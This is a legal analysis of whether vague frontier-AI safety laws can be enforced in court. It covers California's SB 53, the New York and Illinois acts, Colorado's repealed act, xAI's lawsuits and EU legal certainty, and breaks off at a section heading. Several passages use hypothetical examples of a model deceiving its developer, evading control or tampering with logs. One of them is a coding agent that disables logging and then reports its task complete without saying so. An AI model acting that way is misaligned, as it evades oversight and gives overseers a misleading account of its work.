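# Can vague AI safety laws be enforced? Unclear standards, uncertain harm and the cost of litigation

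## What do AI safety laws ask a court to decide?

AI safety laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They aim to prevent large-scale harm, such as a biological attack, a major cyberattack or the loss of human control over a system. Three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed such laws for "frontier" models, the largest and most advanced systems of the day. The European Union has comparable duties in its AI Act. In the three states, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces the law by suing the company, and a court decides whether the company broke it. How hard that decision is depends a good deal on how the legislature wrote the duty.

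Lawyers divide legal duties into rules and standards. A rule has content that the legislature fixes in advance, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour or a duty to report an accident within 15 days. A standard gets its content only when somebody applies it to the facts: drive at a safe speed, take reasonable care. (Reasonable care, the usual test of negligence, is the care a sensible person or firm would take in the circumstances.)

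Colorado has tried both. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. That act was repealed in 2026, before it took effect. Under the replacement, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* summarises, a company that relies on an automated tool for an important decision has 30 days after an adverse outcome to explain the tool's role to the consumer in plain language. A court can check whether the company met that deadline by comparing dates. To apply the reasonable-care duty, it would have had to decide what a sensible developer would have done about bias in that product at that time. The new duty gives consumers an explanation, however, while the repealed one was meant to protect them from discrimination.

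### Three obstacles to enforcement

A duty can be hard to enforce because its meaning is unclear, the facts are uncertain, or proving a breach costs too much. People who argue about AI laws often treat these three problems as one.

A law's meaning is unclear when the court knows what happened but not whether the law's words cover it. California requires developers to report certain cases in which a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's monitoring. Suppose undisputed logs show that a coding agent switched off a logging tool and then declared its task complete without mentioning it. Lawyers could still argue over whether an omission is a deceptive technique, and whether it matters that the model in some sense intended it. A definition would help resolve these questions much more than further testing would.

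Sometimes a law's wording is clear but the facts are uncertain. California also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help an untrained person build a biological weapon. The claim is easy to understand, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle it, and experts disagree about the partial evidence. Defining the law's terms more precisely would not resolve this uncertainty.

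Proof costs too much when records would settle the question but the state cannot afford to obtain them and present them in court. Suppose a company promises in its safety document to run a named set of tests on every model before employees use it widely. Whether it ran the tests has a definite answer, but the evidence is on the company's own servers, scattered across code, chat messages and successive versions of the model. The state would need subpoenas, engineers who can read the material, and time for a long dispute about trade secrets.

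### Whom SB 53 covers, and what counts as catastrophic

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It grew out of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), then convened a working group to develop a different policy framework.

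The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses thresholds for training compute and revenue to determine which developers it covers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same two thresholds, and Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* reports that only a handful of companies exceed them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

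Both numbers are rules, but revenue is easier to check because it appears in a company's accounts. The operation count comes from the developer's own training records, and outsiders can only estimate it, so proving it can be expensive even though the threshold is precise. The California Legislature evidently saw the problem. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year from 2027, and to consider whether someone other than the developer could verify who falls under them.

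The central term is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
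- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

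The figures make this definition look more exact than it is, because they specify the size of the harm but not its probability. The act contains no number that would help a court decide whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of sixty deaths is "material". "Foreseeable", "expert-level" and "meaningful" are also standards that a court would have to interpret. The 50-person threshold would be useful after a disaster, when someone could count the victims, but it settles very little beforehand.

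### The duties, from easiest to hardest to judge

Duties to publish and file are among the easiest for a court to judge, because it takes little work to check whether most of the required documents exist and when they appeared. A large developer must post a frontier AI framework on its website, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. With each new model, every frontier developer must post a transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, they must send the state's Office of Emergency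 Services summaries of any assessment of risk from their own internal use of their models.

Deciding whether a framework is good enough is harder. It has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its mitigations, its use of third-party assessors and the security of its unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). A company that wrote "we use third parties where appropriate" would have described an approach, if only minimally. The California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the act's opening findings, but it let each company choose its own thresholds and mitigations. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the act with ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment. A court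 would probably reject an empty framework, but it would struggle to decide whether one with little detail complied.

The duty to comply with the framework after publishing it has more substance, and how hard it is for a court to apply depends on what the company wrote. If the company promised to run a particular evaluation before release, the court must decide whether it did. If it promised "appropriate safeguards", the court must decide what was appropriate, so the company's document reintroduces the open standard that legislators kept out of the statute. Companies also have an incentive to promise less, because doing so reduces their legal exposure. They can loosen a promise as long as they publish the change and a justification, and the act sets no test for the quality of that justification. Concern for reputation may counter this incentive, since the major developers were publishing such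 frameworks voluntarily before the law required it. But nothing in SB 53 ensures that they will keep making promises specific enough to enforce.

Incident reporting combines an exact deadline with an inexact trigger. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

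- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

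This list leaves out theft of the weights that causes no death or injury, however valuable the weights are. (The act's whistleblower provisions use a separate, wider definition that does count loss of property.) When people have died or been injured, a court has physical evidence and a familiar kind of argument about causes. But deception of the developer need not harm anyone, and the duty to report it can depend entirely on whether the risk of a future catastrophe has increased.

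Companies can also dispute when the deadline for reporting an incident starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a company that never concluded that an event qualified could argue that the period never began. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief trigger. "Reasonable belief" is a standard, and its wording is vaguer than "discovering", but I expect it to be easier to enforce because the state can prove what the engineers knew without having to prove what the managers concluded.

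The prohibition on materially false or misleading statements can be easy or nearly impossible to enforce, depending on the statement. Records can show whether a company ran the tests it claimed to have run. When the statement concerns catastrophic risk itself, the state must establish the truth about that risk, which involves unclear terms, uncertain facts and expensive proof. The prohibition also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest but careless statement is not exempt. Where experts disagree, however, a company can usually point to some who shared its view at the time as evidence that its statement was reasonable.

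SB 53 does not ban creating a catastrophic risk. The legislature's findings mention "due care", but the duties in the act do not. A developer could publish a framework, follow it, report on time, tell the truth, and still release a dangerous model without owing a penalty under the act. The act does not change liability under other law, such as negligence.

A large developer that violates one of the act's duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general may sue for it. The act has no definition of "violation" that settles whether a ten-week delay in publishing counts as one violation or as seventy, one for each day. It also sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, even though several of the duties apply to them.

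### How the other statutes compare

California's design has spread to New York and Illinois. Dunne (2026) says the three states' laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, and their definitions of catastrophic risk are almost word for word the same. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, likewise reports an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that developers publish and implement.

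Part of this convergence came from cuts to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to MultiState, which covers state legislation, the original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself had determined to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such ban. It requires slightly more of the framework than California's law does, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

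Colorado has also repealed its reasonable-care duty. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Counting SB 1047's, three open-ended safety duties have now disappeared before any court could apply them. This is weak evidence that the duties were unworkable in court, because the law firm Lowenstein Sandler records a federal legal challenge to the Colorado act and significant industry criticism of it, either of which could have led to the repeal of a workable standard.

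*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the annual independent audit as the requirement that takes Illinois's law beyond those of California and New York. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, failure to obtain the audit is itself a violation, and is simple to prove. Latham & Watkins give the same penalties and enforcer for the signed act.

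The European Union kept more open-ended wording in its AI Act. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can fine a provider directly, and judges review the fine afterwards.

| Law | Operative terms | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Publish and follow own framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; no materially false statements | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
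| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Similar duties; framework "in detail"; incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028) | Similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours; annual independent audit | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
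| Colorado's 2024 AI Act (repealed, never in effect) | "Reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation, under the state's general consumer protection law |
| Colorado SB 26-189, its replacement (from 1 January 2027) | Notice, correction and human review where a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation, under the same law |
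| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate models; "assess and mitigate" systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; "adequate" cybersecurity | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum penalties in the three frontier laws are low for the companies covered. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a firm at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger firms. The law firm Fisher Phillips quotes the Illinois attorney general, Kwame Raoul, as saying at the signing that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough". With penalties this low, a state may also hesitate to spend more on proving a case than a court could award.

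### Who must prove what

The burden of proof is one side's duty to prove a fact. In a civil case, whoever brings the claim must normally show that the fact is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. This is the default in California's Evidence Code, and SB 53 sets no other standard for penalty actions.

In a suit over a company's failure to report deception by its model, the attorney general would have to show that the company exceeded the computing and revenue thresholds and that its model used deceptive techniques to subvert controls or monitoring. The attorney general would also have to show that the deception occurred outside a test designed to elicit it, that it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and that the company discovered it but did not report it within 15 days. The claim fails if even one of these is unproven, and the company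 does not have to prove that its model was safe.

The "more likely than not" standard applies to whether a material risk exists, not to whether a catastrophe will happen. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 3% and another at 0.001%, and the judge regards 3% as material and 0.001% as negligible. The state proves a material risk if the judge finds the first figure more likely to be right, even though both experts think an attack is improbable. If the judge cannot choose between the experts, the state fails to prove the risk because it bears the burden of proof, which favours the developer on questions that divide AI researchers.

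Legislatures can shift that burden, and California's did so for whistleblowers. An employee who sues over retaliation must show by a preponderance of the evidence that a protected disclosure contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a more demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Colorado's 2024 act would have helped companies instead. A developer that met the act's documentation and other requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted that presumption.

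It is less clear who must prove good faith under SB 53's exception. The Evidence Code generally requires each side to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence, which suggests that the developer would have to prove its good faith. No clause in the act confirms this, and a defendant could argue that the state must prove unreasonableness.

Private citizens mostly cannot enforce these laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois acts expressly bar private lawsuits, while California's lets only the attorney general seek penalties but has no such express bar.

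The attorney general therefore has to prove a violation even though the developer holds most of the evidence. A California developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 doesn't give the state any new power to inspect that information. If the state suspects a violation, it starts with the redacted documents, incident reports and anything employees have disclosed, and has to obtain the rest through ordinary subpoenas and pre-trial discovery.

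## When is a law too vague to enforce?

A developer can go to federal court before the attorney general collects that evidence and argue that the law is too vague for anyone to enforce. The argument is based on the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court refuses to enforce a law that either gives people no fair notice of what they must or must not do, or is so open-ended that officials can enforce it arbitrarily.

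A law can give fair notice without being precise. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court said that no one can expect "mathematical certainty" from language, and it upheld an Illinois city's ban on noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The ordinance had no decibel limit, but the justices thought a demonstrator could tell what it covered, because the test was whether the noise interfered with lessons at a particular school.

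In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law because it allowed arbitrary enforcement. The law required people who wandered the streets to give the police "credible and reliable" identification on request, and each officer could decide what counted as credible. Officers had detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in two years.

In *United States v. Williams* (2008), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact the government has to prove, not when a clear fact is hard to prove. A developer therefore has no vagueness defence just because experts disagree about whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but it might have one if nobody can say how much help would be too much.

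### What makes the test stricter or looser

Courts test some laws for vagueness more strictly than others. The usual starting point is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which a shop challenged a village's licensing rule for goods "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule and explained why it had applied a lenient test.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation than in other laws, because businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and can often ask a regulator what it means. They also tolerate more when the penalty is civil, because someone who misreads the law faces a financial penalty rather than prison. The same is true when a law punishes only people who know they are doing what it forbids, since they have a weak claim that they weren't warned. But courts are much stricter when a law threatens constitutional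 rights, especially free speech, because people who are unsure what is forbidden will keep quiet to be safe.

*Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) is probably the closest of the classic cases to an AI safety law. A federal regulation told drivers carrying explosives or inflammable liquids to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". A lorry full of carbon disulphide exploded in the Holland Tunnel and injured about sixty people. The trucking company argued that "practicable" was too vague for a criminal charge. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because prosecutors had to prove that the company knew of a safer practicable route, or had deliberately avoided finding out.

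Large companies can still win these cases. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Federal Communications Commission had toughened its policy on isolated swear words and brief nudity, then applied it to programmes that Fox and ABC had already broadcast. ABC and its affiliates faced penalties of nearly $1.24 million. The Court set aside the findings against both broadcasters because neither had fair notice, but it left the policy itself in place. An AI developer could more plausibly win a ruling like this than have a whole statute declared void. The developer would escape one penalty, but the state could enforce the same duty against everyone from then on.

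### Matters of degree and imaginary markets

Most safety laws turn on a matter of degree: how much risk is too much, or how much care is enough. The Supreme Court accepted such laws more than a century ago in *Nash v. United States* (1913). Prosecutors had charged executives in the turpentine trade under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which the Court had recently interpreted as banning only "undue" restraints of trade. The executives said that no one could know in advance which restraints a jury would think undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that the law is full of cases in which a man's fate depends on his estimating "some matter of degree" as the jury later will. The same act of killing can be murder, manslaughter or an accident depending on how dangerous it was in the circumstances the killer knew about. (The executives' convictions fell anyway, because the trial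 judge had misdirected the jury.)

A year later Holmes wrote the opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914), which reached the opposite result. Kentucky's courts had read the state's antitrust laws to forbid combinations that sold goods above or below their "real value", meaning the market price under fair competition and normal conditions. The state had convicted International Harvester over the price of harvesting machines. To obey, the company would have had to work out what farmers would have paid in a normal market without the combination, though the real market kept changing. Holmes said this demanded "gifts that mankind does not possess".

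Both laws were imprecise, and both cases involved criminal penalties on businesses. Holmes explained the difference by saying that antitrust defendants like Nash could usually stay safe by using common sense, because they had many earlier civil cases and familiar commercial practice to guide them. A manufacturer in Kentucky had no comparable guidance about a market that did not exist.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) made a similar distinction about risk. A federal statute imposed a minimum of 15 years in prison on people who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies. Its definition of a violent felony included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Under earlier decisions, judges had to ignore what the defendant had done and assess the risk in the "ordinary case" of his crime. The statute gave them no way to decide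 whether an ordinary extortionist threatens to break someone's legs or posts a letter threatening to reveal an affair.

The Court held the clause void because it left uncertain both how to estimate the risk of an imagined crime and how much risk was enough. Scalia, writing for the majority and citing *Nash*, said the Court did not doubt that a law could constitutionally apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. The government had warned that dozens of statutes used similar words, but under this reasoning nearly all of them were safe.

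In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court had said that a company challenging a law on its face (in general, not only as applied to the company's own conduct) must show that the law is vague in all its applications. *Johnson* also helped challengers by rejecting the idea that a vague law survives just because some conduct clearly falls within it.

### "Material risk" and "reasonable care" for an AI developer

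SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" from a developer's own work on a frontier model. A judge would therefore look at that model, its test results, its safeguards and what the company knew about its users, all of which is real conduct in *Johnson*'s sense. A statute would have *Johnson*'s defect if it made developers liable whenever "a model of this type" ordinarily posed a material risk, because the judge would have to invent a typical model with typical safeguards and users. SB 53 uses a general category, the computing threshold, only to decide which developers it covers.

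The comparison with *International Harvester* is less favorable to the state. To estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a biological attack, a developer has to assume an attacker with a given level of skill and estimate how far he would have got without the model. California's definition requires this last step because it excludes publicly available information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The developer must therefore compare actual conditions with hypothetical ones, which is roughly what Kentucky required of the harvester company.

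However, a developer can test part of this comparison by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, then measuring how far each gets with a harmless version of the task. International Harvester could not test how Kentucky's market would have behaved without a combination. The developer also knows more about its model than anyone else, including the state. These differences make "foreseeable and material risk" closer to the standard in *Nash* than to the one in *International Harvester*, at least for risks on which the company has some evidence. For a risk that no one has found a way to test, such as a future model escaping human control, applying the definition is much closer to guessing.

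"Reasonable care" looks safer, because courts have applied it for generations to railways, medicines and other technologies that were new at the time. Juries use it to decide whether a defendant took enough care in circumstances that actually happened. But Holmes reasoned that the *Nash* defendants had fair notice because precedent and familiar practice showed them what was safe. Frontier AI developers have only a few years of practice to go on, and much of it differs between companies and changes with each generation of models. A developer that ran respectable tests but skipped an expensive new one might not know whether it had been careless.

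That uncertainty would not help a developer that ran no tests. Almost any expert would call that unreasonable, and under *Hoffman Estates* a company whose own conduct is clearly forbidden cannot challenge the law as vague when applied to others. A reasonable-care duty would therefore probably be enforceable against the worst conduct from the start, but against borderline conduct only after courts, regulators or the industry had developed some practice in applying it.

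### xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act, which set a duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, could have tested this. On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to stop him enforcing the act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The company's six constitutional claims included vagueness, free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

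xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) attacked most of the act's important terms:

- "Algorithmic discrimination" covered unlawful treatment based on "actual or perceived" characteristics. xAI asked who had to do the perceiving, and how "differential treatment" differed from "impact".
- An exemption allowed efforts to increase diversity or redress "historical discrimination". xAI asked how far back this went, and whether it included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century.
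- A system was "high-risk" if it was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, which included any use of AI to generate any content that served as a basis for the decision. xAI said that this took in virtually every use of AI.
- "Reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" were, in xAI's words, "undefined and uncertain".
- Developers had to provide "high-level summaries" of training data and a "general statement" of foreseeable uses. xAI asked how high-level and how general.

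These objections vary in strength. The one about "substantial factor" is mostly that the act was broad, and a broad law can still be clear. The one about reasonable care is weak, because xAI does not explain in its vagueness claim why a phrase that juries apply in ordinary negligence cases would be unintelligible here. It came closer to an explanation elsewhere in the complaint, when it said that a developer adjusting its model to remove bias could not tell when it had adjusted enough. The exemption for historical discrimination was probably the easiest part to challenge as vague, since a company could not tell from the act which past wrongs qualified.

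xAI also objected that the legislature had left the attorney general, the act's only enforcer, to fill in its meaning by writing rules. It said that this invited arbitrary enforcement. But *Hoffman Estates* counts a company's ability to get clarification from officials in a law's favour, and rules published in advance give more notice than a prosecutor's decision in a particular case. xAI's point has more force for a period in which the duties apply and the rules do not yet exist.

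The US Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities and by exempting some discrimination that promoted diversity (Justice Department, 2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) notes that equal protection was the department's only ground. Little can be inferred from this about the merits of xAI's vagueness claim, because the department intervened under a civil rights statute that gives it a right to join equal-protection cases, as the judge explained in the order allowing it in.

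Colorado did not defend the act in court. On the day the Justice Department intervened, xAI and the attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the case and pause enforcement, and the department made a similar request. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that they cited the possibility of a new or amended law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause on 27 April. The order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, cites the parties' agreement and the costs they would save, but does not discuss whether the act was constitutional.

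The pause gives companies unusually broad protection. The attorney general cannot investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block the law while the case continues. xAI had not yet made that request. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, so companies that break the new law in its first weeks may never face a state investigation for it.

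Colorado passed that replacement in May. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what the new law dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, annual impact assessments, and a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework and fixed the violations they found. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the change might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, meaning a court would have nothing left to decide on those claims.

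The lawsuit is still open, although Colorado has replaced the statute it challenged. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that Colorado adopted final rules under the new law in November 2026, which gave xAI 28 days to request an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. It cautions that xAI may not file. The order sets no other end date for the pause.

No court ruled on whether Colorado's 2024 act was too vague, so its repeal set no precedent against using "reasonable care" in AI law. The replacement also uses open-ended terms. It covers tools that "materially influence" a decision and requires "meaningful" human review where commercially reasonable. But the state has tried to narrow these terms through rules before enforcing them. Jones Walker notes that an October draft would have added detail on what makes a review meaningful, including the reviewer's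 training.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A court has ruled provisionally on whether California's AB 2013 is too vague. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The summary must cover twelve listed topics, such as the datasets' sources, their size, and whether they include copyrighted or personal information.

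xAI sued three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes trade secrets as the centre of the case, but xAI also claimed that the law was vague. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* gives the company's best example. Could a developer simply name "the Internet" as a source, or did it have to list particular places, such as the Library of Congress? In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that developers would have to disclose too much in order to be safe, and would lose trade secrets by doing so.

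On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for central California refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a legal blog, reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal conceded that the phrase "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but thought the list of topics after it made up for this. Because the list was not exhaustive, xAI said it could not know what else to include. Bernal answered that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, had upheld laws with no list of factors.

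He was also unimpressed by the claim that "dataset" had no clear meaning, since xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty. It had not alleged that the term was ambiguous by the standards of the industry. On whether the law covered systems licensed from other companies, Bernal said that xAI had not shown it had any. He treated the case as a challenge to the law only as it applied to xAI, so hypothetical problems for other developers did not count. (xAI's motion had in fact attacked the law on its face as well.)

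Bernal left one of xAI's questions open. The law refers in some places to data used to "train" a system and in others to data used in its "development", and he said he would need evidence of what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the words. He concluded that xAI had not shown, on the evidence so far, that it was likely to win on vagueness, but that later evidence could change this. On free speech, he saw a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that xAI would succeed.

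xAI appealed. A Ninth Circuit panel seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports, and the judges cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. That suggests they were more interested in compelled disclosure than in vagueness. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

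One court has considered whether an AI transparency law is too vague and, on a limited record, found the challenge unlikely to succeed. Its reasoning would apply fairly well to SB 53's framework duty, which also combines a loose instruction (describe how the company "approaches" a subject) with a list of subjects. The remark about xAI's own vocabulary may matter more, because companies that publish frameworks full of capability thresholds and risk categories will find it hard to tell a judge that they do not know what such terms mean. But Bernal's ruling concerned facts about data that already existed, and no ruling in these two cases considered words such as "material risk".

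### How exposed are the frontier laws?

A company that wanted to void part of a frontier law for vagueness would do best to challenge California's duty to report a model's deception. The duty applies when the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to a disaster. An engineer who discovers that a model has tampered with its logs must therefore decide whether the increase in risk, the risk itself and the developer's contribution are each material. The act sets no numerical threshold for any of the three.

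This resembles the combination that the Supreme Court rejected in *Johnson*, since it is unclear both how to estimate the risk and how much risk is enough. There are no past cases and little settled practice to consult. Because the law requires companies to speak, a court could apply a stricter test. A court might also worry about arbitrary enforcement, since the attorney general can choose which of a handful of well-known companies to pursue, and some of them have political enemies.

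Making a penalty civil does not fully protect a law from a vagueness challenge. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court applied *Johnson* to a civil deportation law. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that many civil penalties are now harsher than criminal ones and deserve the same scrutiny. SB 53's fines are arguably one of these harsh civil penalties, although they are small compared with the revenues of the companies they apply to.

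The state has good replies to most of these objections. The judge would have logs of a real episode and would not have to imagine an ordinary case of deception. The companies are large, well advised and more expert than the regulator. Caution would also be only a small burden on them. Courts worry about vague speech laws because people who are unsure what is allowed stay silent, but a developer unsure whether to report an incident would just send an unnecessary report. xAI's complaint about over-disclosure was stronger in the AB 2013 case because that law makes developers publish the information, while an incident report under SB 53 goes to a state office.

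The deception duty would probably survive a facial challenge. A penalty in a borderline case would be more vulnerable, particularly the first one, because a court could cancel it for lack of notice, as the Supreme Court did in *Fox*, and leave the duty in force. If a court voided the duty, it could still uphold the rest of the act, including the filing deadlines and the other reporting duties. Such a ruling could still threaten the New York and Illinois laws, because their definitions of catastrophic risk are almost identical to California's. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind courts in those states, but lawyers would certainly cite it.

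The other duties in SB 53 are safer from a vagueness challenge. The ban on materially false statements uses a test that fraud law has long relied on, and its exception for statements that were both honest and reasonable protects a company that misjudged an unsettled question. The duty to follow a published framework mostly holds a company to its own words, so the company could hardly claim that it had no notice of a specific promise. But a judge might well read a vague promise in the company's favour.

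### Legal certainty in the European Union

EU law deals with the same problem through the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and precise and their effects to be foreseeable to the people they bind. It is a general principle of EU law, so EU legislation itself must comply with it. The principle also applies to problems other than vague wording. In *Skoma-Lux* (2007), the Court of Justice held that Czech authorities could not enforce an EU customs regulation against a wine importer because the EU had not yet published it in Czech.

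The line between civil and criminal penalties matters less in EU law than in the United States. The Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. But EU judges accept a good deal of open-ended language. In *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2008), a chemical company that had joined a cartel challenged the regulation under which the European Commission had fined it. The regulation allowed fines of up to 10% of turnover, and its only instruction for setting them was to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The company lost, largely because a prudent firm with legal advice could predict the approximate level of a fine from the Commission's earlier decisions and the courts' case law.

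US courts concentrate on the statute and how courts have interpreted it, while EU judges, as in *Evonik Degussa*, give more weight to the guidance that has developed around a law. In the US, a company can often sue before anyone enforces the law, as xAI did twice. A company can rarely challenge an EU regulation directly, because it must act within about two months and show that the regulation affects it individually. It normally has to wait for a decision against it and then raise legal certainty as a defence.

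Under Article 55 of the AI Act, therefore, a provider would probably make the argument only after the Commission had fined it, for example for failing to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The outcome would depend heavily on what the Commission had already published. If its guidance or code of practice described the missing safeguard, the provider would be in much the same position as the chemical company. If the Commission had published nothing on the point, or had suggested that the provider's approach was acceptable, the judges could reduce or annul the fine but leave the word "adequate" in the law.

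## How do courts judge harm that has not happened yet?

Even a safety law that is clear enough to enforce can pose a hard problem for a court, because the disaster it guards against has not happened. Courts sometimes stop harm in advance, usually by granting an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. Whoever asks for an injunction must first show that the dispute belongs in court, and then that the danger is serious enough to justify the order.

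### Who can sue, and when

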